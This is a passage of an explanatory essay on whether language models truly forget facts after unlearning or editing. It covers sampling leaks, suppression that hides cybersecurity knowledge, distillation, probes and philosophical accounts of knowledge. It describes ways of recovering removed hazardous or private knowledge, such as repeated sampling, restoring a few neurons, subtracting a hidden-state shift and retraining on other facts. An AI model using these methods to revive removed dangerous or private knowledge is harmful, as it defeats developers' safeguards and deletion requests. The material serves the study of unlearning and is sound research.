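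Asking the same question many times can also recover a forgotten answer. An answer with a 2% chance of appearing in each response has about a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50. Most benchmarks record only the model's most likely response, but *Leak@k* measures the probability that forgotten information appears in at least one of *k* random responses. On TOFU and two other benchmarks, the information kept reappearing across unlearning methods. A model can also guess correctly after enough attempts, so this test too needs a comparison with a model never trained on the fact.

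### Two kinds of suppression

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which Anthropic published on November 23, 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked inside public models trained to forget material related to the cybersecurity part of WMDP to see what the training had changed. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

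According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, some of these models scored close to 25% when asked to choose among four lettered options. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

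A model choosing at random would answer only a quarter of them correctly. The comparison may still overstate how much knowledge survived, because some of the questions a model once answered correctly have wrong options that are easy to rule out. Testing a model never trained on the material would show how many.

新智元 describes two kinds of suppression. In one, the model learns to detect text about the targeted subject, and this detection disrupts its later calculations. The model works normally on other subjects. This resembles a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off, except that the developer wants the effect. The methods with the lowest multiple-choice scores seem to work this way.

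In the other kind, the model reaches the right answer partway through its layers, but later calculations suppress it before the output. Training caused this by greatly strengthening some neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. This is closer to the matrix in which Toronto narrowly outscores Seattle.

A model can also fail the probability test without having lost the facts. Two unlearning methods had moved the hidden states for cybersecurity questions in a shared direction, much like the common shift in Palit and colleagues' work. When the researchers corrected for this movement, the share of questions for which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. The correction was the same for every question, so at least some of these facts must have survived.

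In several models, undoing the changes to a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons also made suppressed answers the top-ranked ones again. Restoring weights can put a lost fact back, but so few neurons are unlikely to have supplied many separate answers. In 15 of 18 cases in their companion study of how models recall facts, Shone and Dunlap had to disable between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a single fact.

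In that companion study, researchers interfered with the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named another Latin American writer, Jorge Luis Borges. A model can therefore give a plausible wrong answer whether a fact is hidden or has actually become unavailable.

Suppression can also damage knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, even when the targeted facts remain in the model. Ko, Just, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for such damage outside the standard benchmarks. In the worst case, an unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of their test questions, all of which the original model could answer.

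### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a model could behave exactly like one never trained on the material to be forgotten and still hold that material. They pretrained a small model (100 million weights) on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model of the same size on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions were almost identical.

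This was perfect unlearning by any test of ordinary behavior. But when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the model that had once known the language learned it much faster. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division in a model that had also learned addition and subtraction. A model can therefore score perfectly on behaving like a never-trained model and still have hidden knowledge.

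They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the same predictions, a method called distillation. It learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model did. The new model copied the behavior but did not receive the weights that held the hidden knowledge.

A developer who needs unlearning has no reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues next distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Distillation slowed relearning considerably for all three unlearning methods they tried, in some cases almost to the speed of a model trained on filtered data. Retraining on Korean itself teaches the language, but comparison with a model that had never seen Korean shows how much of the relearning speed came from hidden knowledge.

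How well distillation protects the model depends on how well the unlearning worked. In arithmetic, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the operations it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to forget. Another method, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over possible answers, reached 80% and 1.3%. Distillation protected the model less well after RMU than after this method.

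Distillation might also transfer some hidden facts, because the new model learns from all the probabilities, not just the top answer. If an unlearned model ranks Toronto first and Seattle a close second as the Space Needle's location, a faithful copy will do the same. Many of the models in Anthropic's study still gave the right answer the highest probability of the four options, so copying their predictions could preserve much of what the developer wanted to remove. Lee and colleagues mostly tested broad skills, and the held-out-fact test would be a good way to check whether distillation removes individual facts.

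Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version that damages the unlearned model before repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

The number α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. When α is zero, nothing changes, and when both are one, the weights are random. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned model's predictions. More damage gives more protection against relearning but requires more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the protection of perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

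### Keeping the facts out of pretraining

Filtering the data before pretraining is the most secure option in principle, since no one can recover a fact from a model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues' experiments use a model trained on filtered data as the standard for judging other methods.

Those experiments had perfect filters, because Korean is easy to separate from English. A filter for private or dangerous information has to find it in an enormous amount of mixed text, where one missed document may be enough to teach the fact. Lee and colleagues consider sufficiently precise filtering impractical at that scale. Filtering also can't prevent a model from inferring a fact from the harmless text that remains, and it doesn't help with a deletion request that arrives after training.

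Developers can also prepare for removal during training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a chosen subset of a model's weights, which developers can then remove. They don't have to find the knowledge later, but any facts the model also stores elsewhere would remain.

### Does editing a fact remove the original answer?

Editing methods such as ROME try to replace an answer rather than remove it. In a memory with a single matrix, such an edit can erase the original answer completely. The best-fitting matrix for the two towers has the rows (1, −0.75) for Seattle and (0, 1.25) for Toronto. If we use ROME's formula to move the Space Needle to Toronto, the rows become (0, 0) and (1, 0.5). The memory now places both towers in Toronto, and Seattle scores zero for every key.

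A real model has many layers, and others may also contribute to the original answer. One way to check whether the original answer survives an edit is to give the edited model unrelated training and see which answer it then favors. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits last by fine-tuning edited models in 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training settings. One of their datasets also provides evidence about the original answers.

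In that dataset, CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if it makes a chosen false answer more probable than the true one. If an edit stops working, the true answer must have become more probable than the false one again. The table gives results for AlphaEdit, a method designed to limit the effect of edits on other knowledge, after fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

| Model | Number of edits | Fine-tuning | New answer ahead before | New answer ahead after |
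|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1,000 | All weights | 98.0% or more | 98.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,000 | All weights | 100.0% | 21.9% |
| Llama 2 | 1,000 | LoRA | 99.1% | 52.4% |
| Llama 2 | 10,000 | LoRA | 87.4% | 37.9% |

In GPT-2 XL, the original answer overtook the new one for 78% of the facts, which suggests that many original facts survived editing. The commonsense questions are unlikely to have retaught the model so many specific facts. If training on them had merely scrambled its knowledge, each answer should have come out ahead about half the time, as in the Llama 2 model with 1,000 edits. True answers may also be easier to guess than false ones, and the same comparison on facts the model never knew would show how much this contributed to the result.

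The edits in GPT-J hardly changed, but they may have been outweighing the original answers without having erased them.

Fine-tuning can also hide new facts that were added by editing a model. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned some models only in the layers that the edits had not changed, and more edits failed than when they fine-tuned every layer. The weights that carried the edits stayed the same, so the models still stored the facts from the failed edits but could no longer retrieve them.

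## Does a model know a fact it cannot produce?

Whether a model still knows a fact that it stores but can't retrieve depends on what counts as knowing it. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, about whether language models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists were almost evenly split (31% no, 34% yes). In both groups, more people thought that models could have knowledge in theory than said they do (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Fierro and colleagues attribute these disagreements mainly to different definitions of knowledge.

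### Knowledge as an ability

One answer is that knowing a fact means being able to give it reliably, however the question is worded. Calderon and colleagues use a definition like this, requiring a model to succeed on all four of their open questions. This definition fits the usual reason for caring about knowledge, since someone who asks a question gains nothing from a fact the model stores but cannot produce.

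If a model knew only the facts it could produce, a small change to the prompt could create or destroy knowledge. For one of the models trained on invented capitals, replacing a colon with "is" in the prompt corrected nearly every wrong answer. It seems odd to say that the model gained hundreds of facts from this change.

A defender of this view can reply that the ability covers a fixed range of questions, so it doesn't change when a user rewords a prompt. But then what a model knows depends on which questions the researchers choose. GPT-5, for example, knows many more facts if only the two direct questions count.

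Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. *Grammars as objects of knowledge* (Tsohatzidis, 2020) discusses a thought experiment by the linguist Noam Chomsky, in which an English speaker suffers a brain injury that leaves the language centers intact but prevents any use of them, even in thought. The effects later wear off, and the person speaks English again without relearning it. Chomsky concludes that the person knew English throughout but temporarily lacked the ability to use it, so knowledge can't be an ability. The philosopher Anthony Kenny replied that the person kept the ability but could not exercise it. Chomsky called this a new sense of "ability" invented to save the theory that knowledge is an ability. Tsohatzidis sides with Kenny, arguing that football players keep their skill while they sleep, even though they can't use it then.

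If Kenny is right, a model can also keep an ability that a prompt or a round of fine-tuning prevents it from exercising. We then need a way to tell a blocked ability from a missing one. Football players show that they kept their ability by playing the next day without new training. Similarly, a model shows that it kept its ability by producing the fact again without being retaught it, which is also the evidence that it still stores the fact. So an ability view that allows for blocked abilities leads to much the same conclusions as a view based on storage.

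Tsohatzidis limits this argument with the case of a baby who suffers the same kind of injury before learning to speak and dies at ten without recovering. Nobody would say that the child ever knew English. By the same reasoning, a claim that a model knows a fact should rest on evidence that the model has produced or used that fact under some condition.

### Knowledge as stored information

In *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (2012), Rose and Schaffer defend a view that ties knowledge more closely to storage. They discuss Kate, a student who has memorized the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. During the exam she panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", convinced that she is guessing. In *Knowing Without Believing* (2011), Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel report that most people credit characters like Kate with knowledge, but only a minority credit them with belief. Rose and Schaffer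 argue that Kate has both, because the date is in her memory and guides her answer. They say her panic masks the belief, just as packing can stop a fragile glass from breaking when someone strikes it.

An awkward prompt leaves the weights alone, as the packing leaves the glass alone, but fine-tuning changes the weights, which is more like altering the glass. A model that fails after fine-tuning is therefore not quite in Kate's position, even if the fact is recoverable. Rose and Schaffer also require more than storage. They define the relevant kind of belief as information "available to mind", and information that only an outsider with special tools can extract would not clearly qualify.

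Without a restriction like this, almost any trace would count as knowledge. By the standard that Deeb and Roger use for removal, a fact remains if the weights carry any information about the answer. This is sensible for deletion, where any remaining trace is a risk, but as a definition of knowledge it would cover nearly everything in the training data, because even a sentence that appears once changes the weights slightly. Someone with unlimited computing power might work out what the sentence was, even though the model itself cannot use it.

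A decoder is any procedure that reads an answer from a model's weights or hidden states. If the decoder supplies the answer itself, as it can, its success is not evidence that the model knows the fact.

### What a probe adds

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a check for this problem. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Random labels have no connection with language, so they reasoned that a probe could learn them only by memorizing which label went with which word. They then calculated

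selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes perform equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo contains the information, though ELMo may still contain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, interprets low selectivity to mean that we can't tell what the probe relied on.

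Two papers criticize this method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random labels, even though other tests had suggested that the method learns little by itself.

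Later researchers have adapted the control to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a hidden state's position in the reasoning partly predicted its label, so one control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels, which means they had learned more than position.

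The main concern with probes for hidden facts is that they may have learned what right answers usually look like. Training the same probe on a model that never learned the facts would be a better control for this than training it on random labels, which detects memorization.

### Information that a given decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, address the problem of unlimited decoders. They give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the standard measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal it. In practice, someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a stated class of decoders, *V*:

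usable information = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*)

Here *Y* is the answer and *X* is the decoder's input, such as a hidden state. *H*_V(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average value of −log₂ *p* that any decoder in *V* can achieve, where *p* is the probability the decoder assigns to the right answer. *H*_V(*Y*) is the same quantity without *X* as input. If *V* includes every possible decoder, *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*) equals ordinary mutual information, the quantity in Deeb and Roger's definition.

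Suppose a model has learned the hometowns of many people, each equally likely to come from any of 1,024 towns. Guessing leaves 10 bits of uncertainty. After fine-tuning, the model gives the right town a probability of 1/512, which leaves 9 bits, so a decoder that accepts the model's probabilities can use 1 bit. If we also allow decoders that first subtract a common shift, and the right town then gets a probability of 1/2, only 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so 9 bits are usable from the same weights.

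Processing can't increase ordinary mutual information, but it can increase usable information. Decrypting a message, for example, makes it readable without adding to its content. Retraining a model on other facts could similarly make a hidden fact usable. A representation can also hold an answer in such a complicated form that little of it is usable, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out.

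The formula subtracts whatever a decoder could guess without seeing *X*. But a decoder with its own list of hometowns could find a person's name in *X* and look up the answer, and the formula would count that answer as information from *X*. The same paper describes a conditional version, which counts only what *X* adds to something the decoder already has. If the decoder is given the question, it can get the name from there and look up the hometown without *X*, so the conditional version doesn't count that answer.

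A version of this measure for single cases, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses, can be negative. If the fine-tuned model gives someone's real hometown a probability of 1/4,096, a decoder that relies on the model does 2 bits worse than one that guesses.

Usable information makes the storage view workable, but whether a model knows a fact then has no simple yes-or-no answer, because the fact can be available to one class of decoders and unavailable to another. The theory includes no criterion for which class matters for knowledge.

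### Consistency, justification and use

Fierro and colleagues adapt several accounts from philosophy that add further conditions. One, based on Crispin Sartwell's definition of knowledge as true belief, requires a model to believe whatever follows from a fact and nothing that contradicts it. A looser one, based on J. L. Austin, requires only that the belief usually leads to correct predictions on relevant matters. A third, based on Robert Nozick, requires a justification, such as sound reasoning or a source in the training data.

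Fierro and colleagues tried these tests on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model stated this fact and also said that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, but it answered no when asked whether mammals lay eggs. They conclude that it fails the strict consistency test and passes the looser one. It also passes the justification test, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation. The strict result seems harsh, because people who know all about platypuses might also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't.

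Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) showed that a person's justified belief can be true only by luck. In a well-known example of this type, someone mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The conclusion is true only because a real sheep is hidden from view. A model is in a similar position when it reasons from a false statement to the right answer, as Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did.

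Linda Zagzebski tries to exclude luck by requiring that the belief result from aiming at the truth. Her definition was the most popular among the philosophers in the survey, with 62% agreeing, and 57% of the computer scientists also agreed with it. To apply it to a model, researchers would have to distinguish recall from guessing by examining the model's internal workings, and Fierro and colleagues say that how to do this is an open question. The definition closest to pure storage, which counts whatever is in a model's "knowledge bank" as knowledge, was rejected by 84% of the philosophers.

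If knowing a fact requires using it, a model could meet that requirement without ever stating the fact. In the artificial grammar experiment, the model stopped producing certain forms but still used them to predict what came next. In strong models, though, what a model reports usually matches what it relies on. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many of their responses and compared them with the models' answers to a single question asking for a probability. For the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief. Weaker models' answers were less predictive. Neither measure would detect a fact that affected none of the responses.

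### The least intervention that works

Instead of asking whether a model knows a fact, we could report the least that someone has to do to obtain it:

1. Ask a plain question.
2. Reword the question, add a related cue or let the model reason.
3. Supply the possible answers.
4. Change the hidden states or weights without further training.
5. Retrain the model on other facts.

Retraining on the fact itself doesn't belong on this scale. Each of the five steps still needs to be tested on a model that never learned the fact, as a control.

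These steps would be easier to compare in a common unit. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes the length of the shortest program that gets a chosen level of performance from a model. The program can contain a prompt, training data or changes to the weights. Strong performance on tasks such as mathematics and translation could require megabytes or gigabytes before post-training, but less than a kilobyte afterwards. Length is a poor guide for single facts, however, because a very short program could contain the answer itself, such as the name of a town, which takes only a few bytes.

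Philosophers of memory faced this problem when distinguishing prompting from relearning. In *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, Michaelian and Robins (2018) describe a man who sees a magic show, tells a friend about it and then loses his memory in an accident. If the friend later tells him about the show, he relearns what happened rather than remembering it. They discuss a theory by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher that separates the two cases by the role of the outside information rather than its amount. On this theory, a person can need a great deal of prompting and still remember, as long as a trace of the original experience produces the recollection.

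Suppose a model can name Bobby Paterson as the bassist of Love and Money but, when asked about Paterson, can only recognize the band from a list of options. The direct question is then at step 1 and the reverse question at step 3. To choose the band, the model may need only the direct link, which it can use to check each option. This is easy with four candidates but impractical with a million. Xu and colleagues' measure allows for this asymmetry, since some functions are easy to compute but very hard to invert. We can say that the model knows who played bass in the band, but we can't conclude that it has stored a separate link from Paterson to the band.

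**A fact restored by subtracting a shift.** These facts are at step 4. To subtract the shift, Palit and colleagues needed the model's logits and their values before fine-tuning, which someone who only types questions doesn't have. The correction was the same for every person, so the facts about each individual came from the trace in the model. A strict ability view implies that the model stopped knowing these facts and then knew some of them again as it learned about other people. Kenny's description fits better, since it allows that the model kept an ability it could not exercise.

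Retraining a model on other facts can recover an unlearned one. Deeb and Roger retrained models on 628 questions and tested them on 157 others. An answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, so the training answers could carry up to 1,256 bits, four times the maximum of 314 for the test answers. The evidence that the models had stored the test answers is therefore that the facts were chosen so they can't be inferred from one another, not the size of the training set. The recovered facts are at step 5, and they also needed step 3 because the test supplied options.

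It is sometimes unclear whether facts are independent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a measure that could help, the information that a model absorbs from its training examples:

absorbed information = Σ (error on each example before training on it − final error on new examples)

A model that guesses among four options has an error of 2 bits per question. Suppose its error stays at 2 bits for the first 20 training examples and then drops to 0.2 bits for all later ones. It has absorbed 20 × 1.8 = 36 bits from training. On 157 test questions, its total error falls by 157 × 1.8, or about 283 bits. Unless a simple rule connects the answers, the model can't have learned that much from 36 bits of training, so most of it must already have been in the weights.

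The order of the steps depends partly on who is asking, because a user can easily supply options but can't edit the weights, while a company with the weights may find an edit easier than writing good options. The result is also only the least intervention found so far. For everyday purposes, "knows" seems right for facts at steps 1 and 2, where the model supplies the answer itself in normal use, and "stores" is safer for facts that need step 4 or 5. Someone who has asked a developer to delete their home address should care about every step, since any of them might recover it.

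### A word on the tip of the tongue

Calderon and colleagues compare facts that a model has encoded but can't recall to a word on the tip of a person's tongue. The comparison works best for facts that reasoning recovers, because people often find a missing word by thinking about related things or about where they learned it, and models write out related facts before reaching the answer. The common shift also has a parallel in human memory. Palit and colleagues cite experiments from the 1960s in which people's seemingly lost associations returned once interference from other material stopped.

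But a person with a word on the tip of the tongue is confident of knowing it. A model affected by the common shift names the wrong town, and its answer may give no sign that it has stored the right one. The missing word may also come back later on its own, whereas a prompt that fails today will fail tomorrow, apart from random variation, because a model's weights don't change between questions. Facts that return only after someone edits or retrains the model have no close equivalent in ordinary memory.

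Calderon and colleagues also mention the feeling of knowing, in which people predict that they will recognize an answer they can't recall. Their experiment shows that models can recognize such answers, but not that models can predict when they will. Researchers could test this by asking a model, before showing it the options, whether it would recognize the answer.
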